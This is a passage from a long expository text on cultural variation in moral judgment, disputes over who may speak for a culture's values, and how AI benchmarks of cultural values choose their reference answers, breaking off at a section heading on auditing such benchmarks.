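Both dangers arise in a well-known experiment on intentions. In Western countries, people usually judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this holds across ten societies, with 322 participants. Eight were small-scale traditional societies, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Participants heard short stories in which someone struck another person, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. The stories varied in whether the act was deliberate or accidental, or in whether the person had a motive for it or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether it deserved punishment and how it would affect the person's reputation.

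Overall, the odds of a harsher rating were five times as high when the person meant to do the act or had a motive for it. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Intention had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba herders of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber questioned whether these numbers are comparable in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), doubting that "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing in all ten places. The Yasawans had given similar, mild ratings to almost everything, and Sperber suggested that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also set among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another. They regard stealing from a tourist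 resort as more acceptable than stealing from a fellow villager.

Clark Barrett replied that different interpretations of the stories might explain some or even all of the variation. The team had chosen to collect comparable data on many situations in many places, which meant understanding each place in less depth. That is a fair defence of collecting the data, but Barrett's reply weakens the claim in the paper's title that moral judgment itself varies. In a second set of stories, Yasawans judged a man less harshly for hitting someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. They evidently did use the scale to make distinctions, so Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale does not explain everything. People in all ten societies accepted these two excuses, but insanity and honest mistakes made no difference on Yasawa, though they greatly softened judgments in Los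 Angeles.

Barrett and Saxe later argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. People in Madagascar, for example, say that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. The 2016 data fit this argument reasonably well, since the effect of intention varied about as much between kinds of offence as between societies. Asking only about theft would have shown much larger differences between cultures than asking only about food taboos.

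### The doctrine that other minds cannot be known

People in several Pacific societies say that nobody can know what another person is thinking. In 2008, Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey called this the "doctrine of the opacity of other minds" and argued that it affects how people deal with one another, a proposal Alessandro Duranti discusses in *The Anthropology of Intentions*. Barrett and colleagues mentioned the doctrine as a possible reason for the Yasawan results because ethnographers have reported it in the region that includes Yasawa.

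People who profess the doctrine that no one can know another person's mind do not seem to ignore other minds, although the doctrine, taken literally, would make it pointless to ask whether an act was deliberate. Rumsey studied the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea in *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'*. In legal disputes, Ku Waru people say that only God could know why someone committed an offence. Yet Barrett and Saxe report that Ku Waru parents and children refer to lying and deceit much more often than comparable North Americans do. Rumsey interprets the doctrine as a warning not to trust what people say about their own intentions.

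For the Korowai of West Papua, according to *Think Twice*, the doctrine is partly a matter of manners, expressing respect for others' freedom to act as they choose and worry about how unpredictable they are. The doctrine can also be more prominent in ethnographers' accounts than in people's own answers. *Social Opacity*, a questionnaire study in Mexico and the United States, found that Maya participants were less willing than the others to endorse attributing intentions to someone, but that the groups' answers were more alike than different overall.

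Surveys of perceived norms ask questions such as "What do most people here think about divorce?" That is an ordinary question to an American, but in a community where it is presumptuous to say what other people think, a polite person may answer "I don't know" even if she could predict every neighbour's answer.

*Vignettes*, the short stories that researchers use to test moral judgment, typically state the agent's intention as a fact, for example that a man took a bag by mistake. Listeners who doubt what people say about intentions may not accept this. McNamara, Willard and colleagues, in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, checked by asking whether the person in the story had acted on purpose. On a scale from −2 (on purpose) to +2 (by accident), Yasawans rated the stories' accidents almost exactly in the middle. Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans rated them as more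 accidental, by more than a point.

McNamara and colleagues also compared accidents, which cause unintended harm, with failed attempts to harm someone. Yasawans judged accidents slightly worse, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while Indo-Fijians judged failed attempts worse by 0.85 points and North Americans by 0.50. Yasawans did consider intention to some extent, since they judged deliberate harm more severely than accidents. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Yasawans give more weight to outcomes, but part of the difference could arise because Yasawans doubt that the accidents were really accidents. A Yasawan and a Canadian might both believe that honest mistakes deserve forgiveness, but the Yasawan may suspect that the man knew whose bag it was.

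The order of the questions can also change the result. In a second study, McNamara and colleagues first asked people about the thoughts God would or would not want them to have, then asked them to judge a story. Yasawans now judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, reversing the earlier pattern. If a few questions about thoughts can reverse the ratings, the original ratings did not show a fixed Yasawan way of weighing intention and outcome.

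Researchers can reduce the problem by giving evidence of a mistake instead of just asserting one. The story might mention that the two bags looked the same, that it was dark and that the man brought the bag back in the morning. Researchers can also ask listeners whether they believe it was a mistake and account for the answers before comparing societies. Neither precaution helps if listeners think carelessness with another person's property is wrong in itself, because they could accept that the man took the bag by mistake and still blame him for not looking.

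## Who may say what a culture's values are

People who answer a researcher fully and honestly may still disagree about what their society values, and the researcher must then decide whose account to report. *Contested authority* is a dispute over which people or institutions may say what a group's values are. More interviews rarely settle the dispute, because the people interviewed are themselves involved in it.

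### One practice, several accounts

Iranians have argued for generations about whether women must cover their hair. In 1936, Reza Shah's government banned the veil as backward. After the 1979 revolution, the Islamic Republic imposed it, and from 1983 the penal code punished women who went without it. A researcher who relied on the state to describe Iran's values would have reported opposite values in 1936 and 1983.

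Other Iranians gave different accounts. Thousands of women marched in Tehran against compulsory veiling in March 1979, although many women had put on the veil the year before to protest against the Shah. Ayatollah Mahmoud Taleghani, a leading revolutionary cleric, said then that nobody would be forced to wear it, but clerics who favoured compulsion prevailed. From 2014 the exiled journalist Masih Alinejad published photographs that women in Iran had taken of themselves bareheaded. In 2018 the president's office released older polling in which about half of respondents considered the veil a private matter. An old woman who remembered policemen pulling off scarves in the 1930s might have regarded covering as ordinary decency and taken no interest in the law.

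A researcher who treats any one of these accounts as Iran's own is making an assumption about who counts.

| Whose account | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|
| Elders | Older practice defines the culture, and the young are lapsing from it rather than changing it |
| Clergy | The culture's morality is its religion, and the researcher knows which clerics interpret it correctly |
| The state | Rulers express the nation's values rather than impose their own |
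| A numerical majority | Every adult has an equal say, and the researcher has counted the right population |
| The women who must cover | Those who bear the cost of a rule are best placed to say whether the group accepts it |
| Emigrants | People who leave still belong, and their reasons for leaving do not make them unusual |

Some of these assumptions are partly factual. A survey could establish how many Iranians defer to the clergy on questions of dress, but not whether a cleric whom 60% of people follow may speak for the other 40%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an obstacle to any neutral description of a culture's morals, because the researcher has to give some members' opinions an authority that others would dispute.

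### Moody-Adams on insiders who disagree

Moody-Adams, who had questioned Brandt's comparison with the Hopi, developed this objection in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). Descriptive relativists rely on contrasts such as "the Hopi permit this and Americans condemn it". Sodoma (2019) explains in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress* that Moody-Adams thought these contrasts depended on three assumptions from early twentieth-century anthropology: that a culture is an integrated whole, that it is self-contained, and that upbringing determines what its members believe.

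Cultures have always taken ideas from one another through trade, conquest, slavery and colonisation. A researcher who attributes a value to one culture may be describing something that its members borrowed from another or have argued about for centuries.

Cultures are not integrated wholes, so there is no single insider's view for an ethnographer to record. Even in a small traditional society, people differ in sex, age, wealth and authority, and each person has more than one role. A chief and his youngest wife both know the marriage rules as insiders, but they learned them from opposite positions. Slaves and other people at the margins, whom Moody-Adams calls "internal outsiders", see the rules differently again. Upbringing does not make all these people think alike, because each position gives people something to reflect on and perhaps object to.

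As a student, the anthropologist Edward Sapir was shocked to find statements such as "Two Crows denies this" in James Owen Dorsey's nineteenth-century study of the Omaha, a Native American people. One respected Omaha had vouched for a custom or belief, and Two Crows, equally respected, had rejected it. Sapir looked to Two Crows's personal experience for an explanation and decided that Two Crows was not wrong. In *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry*, Sapir objected that colleagues treated the individual as a more or less passive carrier of tradition. He wanted them to start with what particular people who live together think and do.

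Moody-Adams generalized from the case, arguing that informants disagree because they occupy different positions in society. So when they describe "our custom," they are also arguing about how the group should live. An outsider who declares one account to be the culture's own takes a side in that argument.

Moody-Adams's conclusion is stronger where the informants disagree about what their tradition requires than where they disagree about what happened. If Two Crows denied that the Omaha had ever held a certain ceremony, records or other witnesses might show he was mistaken. An outsider can also find out how many people follow a rule and what happens to those who break it. Sodoma notes that Moody-Adams herself accepted that cultures are identifiable, since cultures can have boundaries even if people cross them.

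### The samurai and the passer-by

The danger of choosing the wrong spokesman is clearest when a practice kills people. The philosopher Mary Midgley discussed *tsujigiri*, in which samurai in old Japan are said to have tested new swords by cutting down random passers-by. She imagined a defender who explains the warriors' ideals of discipline and adds that the passers-by accepted the practice in principle. Moody-Adams thought this acceptance implausible. People who might be killed this way had every reason to criticise the custom, whether or not anyone recorded their criticism.

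In *Styles of Moral Relativism*, Miranda Fricker warns that calling such killings acceptable in medieval Japan may amount to "siding with the abuser". She adds that endorsement is a better test than consent, since a thief may think thieves deserve punishment without consenting to his own. A practice can survive without being endorsed, because some people get away with it and others have resigned themselves to it. The samurai may even have had enough power to stop others from forming the habit of calling these killings murder, in which case a lack of recorded protest would be poor evidence of approval. Japan's rulers, themselves samurai, outlawed *tsujigiri* in the early seventeenth century, so not all samurai defended it.

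Ethnographers often try to describe other people as reasonable, partly to counter their readers' prejudices. Lillehammer (2023), in *Moral and Political Philosophy*, lists this as one of the ways moral assumptions enter a description of conduct. It is usually a good habit, but when members of a society disagree, the ethnographer has to decide whom to be generous to. For example, an account that makes the swordsman look honourable is unfair to the passer-by.

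### How one faction's view becomes tradition

Powerful members of a society can also decide which of its practices count as traditional. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), a critique of the idea that each culture has a fixed essence, the philosopher Uma Narayan argues that people with power label some changes as harmless and others as a betrayal of the culture. In Sierra Leone, families had largely abandoned the long and expensive training that used to precede female circumcision, and few people called that a loss of tradition. Yet many still defended the cutting itself as tradition. A researcher who asked only whether the cutting was traditional would have heard yes and missed how selectively people used the word.

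Outsiders can strengthen one faction in the same way. When British officials in early nineteenth-century Bengal considered banning *sati*, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, they consulted Brahmin scholars on Hindu scripture. The historian Lata Mani has argued that this made scripture the test of authentic tradition and the scholars its interpreters, although customs varied widely and most widows did not die this way. The reformer Rammohun Roy had to argue from scripture too, citing texts that recommended an austere life for widows. Officials and Hindus on both sides debated the scriptures at length, but hardly anyone recorded what widows thought.

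The political theorist Seyla Benhabib argued in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that cultures look like bounded wholes mainly to outside observers who want to understand or control them, while participants know their culture as a set of stories that they share but also dispute. She discussed the French dispute that began in 1989, when a school excluded three girls for wearing headscarves. Politicians and commentators debated whether the scarf meant piety, submission or defiance, but paid little attention to what the girls said it meant. France's 2011 ban on face veils raised a similar problem. Supporters appealed to equality between the sexes and critics to tolerance of a minority's practices, but Muslims disagree about whether Islam requires a face veil, so describing it simply as "Muslim culture" takes a side among them.

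The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argued in *Writing against Culture* (1991) that general statements about a people make its members seem more alike, more consistent and less changeable than they are, and more different from the reader. She proposed that instead of writing that a people is polygamous, an ethnographer could describe how one man and his three wives live together, what they quarrel about and how they explain it. Readers would then learn that a senior wife may resent the second marriage and befriend the third wife, but not how common such households are.

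According to Brown (2008), in *Cultural Relativism 2.0*, feminist research of this kind replaced anthropology's picture of morally uniform societies with one in which men and women often have conflicting interests, even in small tribal societies. The new picture can be misused too. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, Volpp objects to the assumption that minority women are victims of their cultures. Someone who explains a woman's hardship by her culture may overlook other causes, as well as what she does to resist or adapt. Critics who quote only women who want to abandon a practice are also choosing who speaks for the culture, as are those who quote only clerics.

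### "Asian values"

In the 1990s several Asian governments claimed to speak for Asia's values. Asian governments meeting in Bangkok in 1993 accepted that human rights were universal but asked other countries to take account of national and regional differences in history, culture and religion. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, told an American interviewer in 1994 that East Asians wanted above all a well-ordered society, and saw the individual as part of a family rather than as separate from it. Critics suspected that appeals to "Asian values" were mainly a defence of censorship and detention without trial.

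Governments had made similar arguments before. Brown recalls that when the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s, Saudi Arabia objected that the freedoms to marry and to change one's religion were Western ideas. In his view, neither that objection nor the later appeals to Asian values did much to slow the spread of universal human rights.

Other Asians contradicted their governments at once. More than a hundred non-governmental organisations met in Bangkok in 1993 and issued their own declaration supporting universal rights. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, answered Lee Kuan Yew by citing the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who held that a people may overthrow a bad king.

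The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known reply to the claim that Asian values are authoritarian in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). About 60% of the world's people live in Asia, and Sen found no values that they all share and that set them apart from everyone else. Asian traditions contain arguments for liberty as well as for obedience. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for religious toleration in the third century BC, and Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. Western traditions are just as mixed, since Plato did not favor individual freedom. Sen also observed that the authoritarian account of Asian values came almost entirely from people in power and their supporters, who are not the only ones entitled to interpret their culture.

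Sen's examples refute the claim that Asian tradition supports only order and discipline. They are much weaker evidence about what Singaporeans valued in 1994, because an emperor's edict shows only what the emperor wanted. Lee could have accepted everything Sen said about Ashoka and still argued that most Singaporeans preferred order.

Surveys can test that narrower claim if researchers ask the right people. In 1994 David Hitchcock, a former American official, compared about a hundred East Asian officials, scholars, journalists and other prominent people with a group of Americans. The East Asians gave more weight to an orderly society and the Americans to individual rights. But a survey of prominent people cannot show whether the public agrees with them, which was the point in dispute.

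Some results from national samples don't fit well with the governments' position. In repeated rounds of the World Values Survey, fewer than one in ten Japanese have said that greater respect for authority would be a good thing, compared with more than half of Americans. This does not show that the Japanese are less deferential, since people who already have plenty of something may not want more of it, as with the GLOBE managers' "should be" answers.

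Better survey questions could show whether Singaporeans rank order above free speech, whether they differ on this from Indians or Germans, and whether young and old agree. *Moral Development in Culture* describes critics who objected to labelling whole continents individualist or collectivist, arguing that people everywhere value both autonomy and interdependence, which surveys can also check.

Even in a perfect survey, people who risk punishment for criticising the government may give the answers they think are safe. A majority that ranks order above free speech has also not necessarily agreed that the government may imprison a journalist, since someone can care more about order and still think the journalist has a right to publish. Whether a majority may override that right is a moral question that a survey of opinions cannot answer.

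### In defence of speaking for a group

Many groups have recognised procedures for settling what their rules are, so authority can be easier to identify than critics of generalisation sometimes suggest. Elders meet, a synod votes or a court decides, and even those who opposed the decision may accept it as the group's rule. An ethnographer who reports the decision and who made it has not invented a consensus.

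Such procedures often establish what the rule is without resolving disputes about the tradition. In 2005 the Navajo Nation Council banned same-sex marriage, the Navajo president vetoed the ban and the council overrode the veto. An outsider can say without taking sides that this was Navajo law. But opponents argued that the ban broke with tradition, because Navajos had long respected the *nádleehí*, people they regarded as neither simply men nor simply women. The council had the authority to decide who could marry, but its vote could not show what earlier Navajos had believed.

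People who disagree can also share standards of argument. Roy and his opponents disagreed about burning widows but agreed that the Hindu scriptures mattered. Kim quoted Mencius because Confucian readers would feel obliged to answer. A description of a society's standards of argument can therefore be accurate even when its members reach opposite conclusions. It may still leave out people who reject those standards, such as an atheist in a debate about scripture.

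Refusing to generalise at all would rule out saying that most Indians in Pew's poll condemned divorce, or that people in many societies disapprove of theft. A woman who wants to change a marriage custom needs to be able to say that it is widespread. People who attack the idea of culture may also have agendas. According to an essay in Items & Issues (2000), some anthropologists take an interest in other peoples' family customs mainly to scorn them. These anthropologists argue that the idea of culture lets local despots answer criticism with "that is our custom". They may be right about the despots, but people with no power can also sincerely defend a custom.

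### Four rules for choosing spokespersons

A researcher who has to report something could follow the majority. This rule gives every person the same weight and does not let the powerful dictate the answer. But the result depends on whom the researcher counts. A custom that most members of a minority support may have little support in the country as a whole, and neither total is correct for every purpose.

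Majorities can also produce a moral code that nobody holds. Suppose a village splits into three equal groups over three rules:

| | Women must cover their hair | Parents should choose a daughter's husband | Divorce is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two-thirds of the villagers accept each of the three rules, but no villager accepts all three. A researcher who goes by the majority on each rule will therefore report a strict code of all three. Publishing how many villagers gave each combination of answers would prevent this mistake.

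Sodoma discusses the philosopher Sonia Sikka's argument that people may agree on norms that developed while some of them had no say. A researcher could correctly report that everyone accepts such a norm and still mislead readers about how it came to be accepted.

Another rule is to ask whoever holds a recognised office, such as a bishop, chief or judge. Office-holders usually know the rules well, and their decisions have consequences. But they are more reliable on what they teach than on whether anyone agrees with it, as the Philippine bishops' opposition to divorce shows. Offices often exclude women or the poor, and a society may have several whose holders disagree. A researcher can at least ask whose judgment people accept, and on which subjects. Otherwise the researcher may repeat what British officials did in Bengal, where their choice of experts helped to decide what counted as tradition.

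The researcher could instead give priority to the people a practice affects most, who are often left out. The Riyadh experiment on women's work, for example, surveyed only husbands, so it could not show what their wives thought. But it can be difficult to decide who is most affected. An arranged marriage affects the couple first, but also the parents who may live with them and the younger sisters whose own prospects may depend on the match. People who suffer from a practice may defend it sincerely, or may have no safe way to object. Their testimony is also better evidence of what the practice does to them than of what the rest of the group believes.

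The remaining rule is to report several accounts side by side and say who gave each one. For Iran in the 2010s, a researcher could have reported that the law required women to cover their hair, that about half of those polled thought it a private matter, and that women and clergy each disagreed among themselves. This preserves the disagreement that the other rules hide. It can still mislead if it gives a rare view as much space as a common one, or if it omits that one side controls the police. Someone also has to choose which accounts to include, and any group that nobody thought to interview will be missing. The rule doesn't help anyone who needs a single answer, including the builders of AI benchmarks who hire a few people to represent a country.

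## How AI benchmarks choose the answer they attribute to a culture

Chatbots now give advice on marriage, money and family quarrels to people in nearly every country. Developers worry that a model trained mostly on English text will give everyone the opinions common in one part of the world. To check for this, they compare its answers with reference answers for each culture. Whoever writes the reference answers has to decide, for each question, whose account of the culture to use.

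### Knowing a culture's values and sharing them

Some tests check whether a model can correctly describe what people in a culture value, and others check whether its own answers resemble theirs. A model can correctly report that most Indians condemn divorce without condemning it in its own answers. Researchers test the first ability by asking how someone from India would answer a question, and they test resemblance by asking the same question without mentioning a country.

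An accurate description of Indian opinion is the correct answer when a benchmark tests whether a model knows what Indians think, but only a point of comparison when it measures how closely the model's own answers resemble theirs. Indians and Swedes differ on divorce, so no model can match both, and a survey cannot establish which group a model should match.

Developers trained Delphi, an early moral-judgment model, on 1.75 million human judgments, most from educated crowd workers in the United States, people paid online for small tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi drew criticism because its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgment, not just a summary of those workers' views. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluators should describe the values a model expresses instead of declaring which ones it should have.

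### Survey results

The simplest source of reference answers is an existing survey. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a set called GlobalOpinionQA at the AI company Anthropic. They took 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each country and question they calculated

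share for an option = people in the country who chose it / people in the country who answered

If 300 of 1,000 Kenyans call divorce morally unacceptable, that option gets 0.3. The reference answer lists the share for each option. The researchers then recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and measured how close the two lists were. They did this once without naming a country and once asking how someone from a particular country would respond, using the same reference answers each time.

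Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that they average over people who disagree. The shares preserve how many people dissent on each question, but not who they are or whether the same people dissent on the next question. The village where most people accept each of three rules, but nobody accepts all three, would look uniformly strict in these data too. The formula as written also leaves out survey weights.

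GlobalOpinionQA is now mainly of historical interest, but Johnson's World Values Benchmark still uses its approach of comparing a model's spread of answers with a country's. Johnson's benchmark also averages over several wordings of each question. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses the European Social Survey instead of the World Values Survey, partly because current models' training data probably includes the World Values Survey's questions and published results. A model that has memorised a results table may do well on those questions but badly on others.

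Other builders run a new survey, such as the one *LKValues* (2026) describes for Sri Lanka alone. The researchers suspected that international questionnaires miss values that matter there, so they asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, to search the internet and propose Sri Lankan values. After discussing the suggestions and removing those that the international questions already covered, they wrote 15 extra questions. Sri Lankans still answer the survey, but chatbots helped choose the questions. This method can't add a value that none of the seven chatbots associates with Sri Lanka, though such a value would be the best test for gaps in models' knowledge.

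### Written guides to etiquette

A guidebook already contains statements about whole countries, so a benchmark builder who uses one need not interview anybody. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, used the Cultural Atlas, a website that several Australian organisations created to teach the Australian public about other cultures. They built their items for 75 countries as follows:

1. They collected the Atlas's etiquette norms on subjects such as dining, visiting and giving gifts.
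2. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write nine short stories for each country and subject. In three a character follows a local norm, in three a character breaks one, and in three the norm has no bearing on what the character does. The reference answers are "yes", "no" and "neutral".
3. They had GPT-4 check the stories against the norms and rewrite the mismatches, over three rounds.
4. They ran two further checks and discarded 93 items, which left 2,633.

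The Atlas, for example, lists leaving a little food on the plate as good manners in Egypt. GPT-4 turned this into a story about Michael, who eagerly finishes everything at a friend's dinner party. The reference answer to whether Michael's behavior is acceptable is "no".

An Egyptian may find Michael slightly rude without thinking he did anything wrong, so a test of etiquette is weak evidence about moral values. A "neutral" answer can also depend on knowing which norm the builders had in mind. In an item for Mexico, Alex shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the reference answer is "neutral" because the norm behind the item concerns complimenting the food. A Mexican who doesn't know that could sensibly say that sharing lunch is acceptable. People who were shown the relevant norm chose "neutral" correctly 98% of the time, but the researchers did not test people who knew only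 the country.

The Atlas's editors interviewed members of many communities and had religious leaders and academics check the entries, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it records only the dominant account of each country. A newer benchmark, CultureLens, inherits this limit. According to *The Culture Within* (2026), its builders used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to extract norms from the Atlas and write a scenario and two possible responses for each. One response follows the "true norm" and the other follows a contradictory norm. An Egyptian who rejects the Atlas's norm would therefore get the item wrong.

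### Choices by website visitors

The largest collection of moral choices used to test AI models began as a study of self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) set up a website where visitors decided whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Each session presented 13 accidents. The characters differed in age, sex, fitness, social status and number. Some were pets, and some were crossing illegally. About 2.3 million people made 39.61 million choices.

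Because the website mixed these features in many combinations, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For age, they calculated how often visitors spared the younger characters and subtracted how often they spared the older ones. Worldwide the difference was 0.49. Since one side always survives, the young survived in about 75% of the choices between young and old. The researchers calculated nine such numbers for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar numbers into three clusters. A country's figure for age doesn't show whether a minority of its visitors consistently favoured the old or most visitors did so occasionally.

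The visitors chose to take part, and only 27% of those who gave personal details were women. Awad and colleagues found that no characteristic they examined, including sex, income and religiosity, reversed the direction of any preference, which makes the imbalance between men and women somewhat less concerning. But this finding can't show how people who never visit such websites would choose, and neither could data from more visitors of the same kind.

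The design also makes visitors choose whether the executive or the homeless person dies, even if they think a car should ignore social status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attributed the apparent preference for unequal treatment to this format and challenged that finding with studies that used a revised format. If they are right, a reference answer such as "people in this country favour executives" may describe how people behave when they cannot refuse the comparison.

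In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used the visitors' choices as reference answers for language models. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages and presented the two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 items. For each of six features, they compared how often the model favoured one side with how often the visitors did. They linked countries to languages using the distribution of each language's speakers.

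The Moral Machine ran in only ten languages, so for most of the 107 languages, Jin and colleagues compare a model's replies in one language with choices that people made in another. They state that the visitors' choices describe human responses and are not a guide to how machines should act. Even as a description, the data cover only one very unusual situation, so they can't show what Kenyans think of divorce, for example.

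### Recruited participants

Researchers who recruit their own participants can choose whom to ask and what to ask about, but the answers they collect may not reveal moral values. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset, people from many countries talked to chatbots and chose between their replies. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, examined the written explanations for choices made in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. People may not mention every reason, and a language model sorted the explanations, but the reply a person prefers is evidently a poor guide to their morals.

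Yao and colleagues then built a replacement, Re³Culture. They recruited over 700 people from Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean cultures. To decide who belonged to each culture, they considered nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and the culture people said they identified with. They also recruited across ages, sexes and either regions or ethnic groups, but didn't claim to match each population exactly.

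Each participant chose a situation from a list, ranked the values that mattered to it, wrote a response and named responses to avoid. Participants did this from two perspectives: what they personally thought and what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Recording them separately distinguishes personal values from perceived norms, whereas an annotator asked only whether an act is "acceptable in Japan" may report either.

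The choice of situations is less satisfactory. GPT-5.2 first discarded any question on which language models playing members of different cultures gave much the same answer. Participants then kept a question only if they rated it at least 4 for importance, realism and how far their own culture would differ from others. These filters remove the subjects on which cultures agree, as well as any differences that didn't show up in the models' answers. Re³Culture is therefore a good source on how Koreans think about the situations they chose, but it would exaggerate how much Koreans and Singaporeans differ in general.

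### Country labels

Most benchmarks attribute answers to countries because surveys and guidebooks are already organised by country. When a country's data is missing, builders sometimes use a neighbour's. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked whether models built in the United States, Poland and China would each best match people in their home country. Poland was absent from the World Values Survey's seventh wave, so they used Slovak answers to represent Poland and Central Europe. They argued that both countries are post-socialist, have a Catholic heritage and lie close together on the Inglehart–Welzel map, but did not claim that their populations are identical.

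The comparison uses only one question, about how important God is in the respondent's life. A country's position on the map summarises answers to ten questions, so two countries close together on the map can still differ considerably on one of them. A Polish model that matches Slovaks' answers badly might therefore still match Poles' answers well. The researchers could have compared the model with Poles directly, because Poles answered the same question in the 2017 round of the European Values Study.

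Wightman and colleagues tested how well a person's country predicts their agreement with language models. They used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024, and put the same questions to ten models. A person's answer to each question scored higher the closer it was to the model's. The researchers averaged each person's scores and tried to predict the averages from the person's country, from 15 other characteristics such as education, income, religion and age, or from both.

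Country alone accounted for between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was roughly as much as the 15 other characteristics combined, or more. Country and those characteristics together accounted for between 28% and 43%. Adjusting for the mix of people in each country hardly reduced the differences between countries, so differences in characteristics such as education or income do not alone explain why Swedes resemble the models more than Bulgarians do.

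Country mattered much less for most of the models on the 21 portraits from Schwartz's questionnaire, which describe broad priorities, than on the full set of questions, which included opinions on practical and political matters. These scores are only an indirect guide to how much Europeans differ from one another, because they measure people's distance from a model, and two people can be equally far from it on opposite sides. The scores do suggest that a benchmark with only country labels discards a good deal of useful information, as would one with only social characteristics.

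### Missing answers

Some people say they don't know, and others refuse to answer. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people call an act wrong, 20 call it acceptable and 30 refuse. Scoring "wrong" as −1 and "acceptable" as +1, a builder could report any of the following:

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 71% wrong, 29% acceptable (average −0.43) |
| Keep them as a separate option | 50% wrong, 20% acceptable, 30% refused |
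| Count them as neutral, or 0 | Average −0.30 |

Czolgowski and Iyasele left refusals out. At least some GlobalOpinionQA items keep "don't know" or "refused" as an option, which preserves that information but requires a model to predict how often people will decline to answer.

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) converted World Values Survey answers to a scale from −1 to +1 and gave 0 to everyone who refused, didn't know or had no recorded answer, reasoning that a lack of opinion should not push the score either way. But adding zeros pulls an average towards the middle. In the raw counts on divorce, about a tenth of the Dutch cases have no number, and applying this rule to them would lower the Dutch average from 8.19 to about 7.91 on the original ten-point scale. Egypt's average would hardly change, because nearly everyone there gave a number. The gap between the two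 countries would shrink by almost a tenth without any change in opinion.

The same researchers also used Pew data, which includes "not a moral issue" as an option, and scored that answer as 0 too. A person who thinks divorce has nothing to do with morality therefore gets the same score as one who is afraid to answer. Where many people hide their opinions out of fear, this rule could make the population look indifferent.

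Models also decline to answer some questions, and researchers may leave those questions out. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions. Czolgowski and Iyasele considered using questions on abortion and homosexuality but chose the one about God, partly because they feared refusals. Benchmarks built this way will tend to omit the subjects people disagree about most sharply.

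### Question formats and checks

A benchmark with fixed options is easy to score, but the options may not match how people think about a case. Yao and colleagues used each participant's answers to Schwartz's portraits, an abstract questionnaire, to predict which of two values the person would rank higher in a concrete case. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the failure may come from the language model that translated participants' own value words into Schwartz's categories. But priorities also changed with the subject. On average, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and rights, but self-direction was clearly ahead in questions about people's own life choices.

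People can also give the same answer for different reasons. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public order. A benchmark that recorded only their conclusion would omit this difference, which might lead them to disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

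*Lessons Without Borders?* uses stories instead of direct questions. According to its 2026 survey protocol, participants read a story in their own language and choose which of two morals better expresses its central lesson. Language models wrote some of the morals. Every moral was translated, including those written in the participants' own language, so that clumsy wording would not give away the foreign ones. This format lets people respond to a detailed case, but it tests how they interpret a story, and a reader can correctly identify a lesson about obedience while rejecting it.

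Benchmark builders usually check their items, but the checks test different things. For *NormAd*, crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India compared 300 items with the Atlas's norms and endorsed, on average, 84% of what they checked. This is fair evidence that GPT-4 turned the Atlas into stories correctly, but not that Egyptians agree with the Atlas, because an American worker can confirm that a story matches a norm without knowing whether Egyptians hold it. In a more direct test of agreement, three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories for their own country. Their majority answers matched the reference answers about 92% of the time, but nobody ran this test for the other 72 countries, and graduate students are not typical of people in any of these countries.

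### An audit of cultural benchmarks

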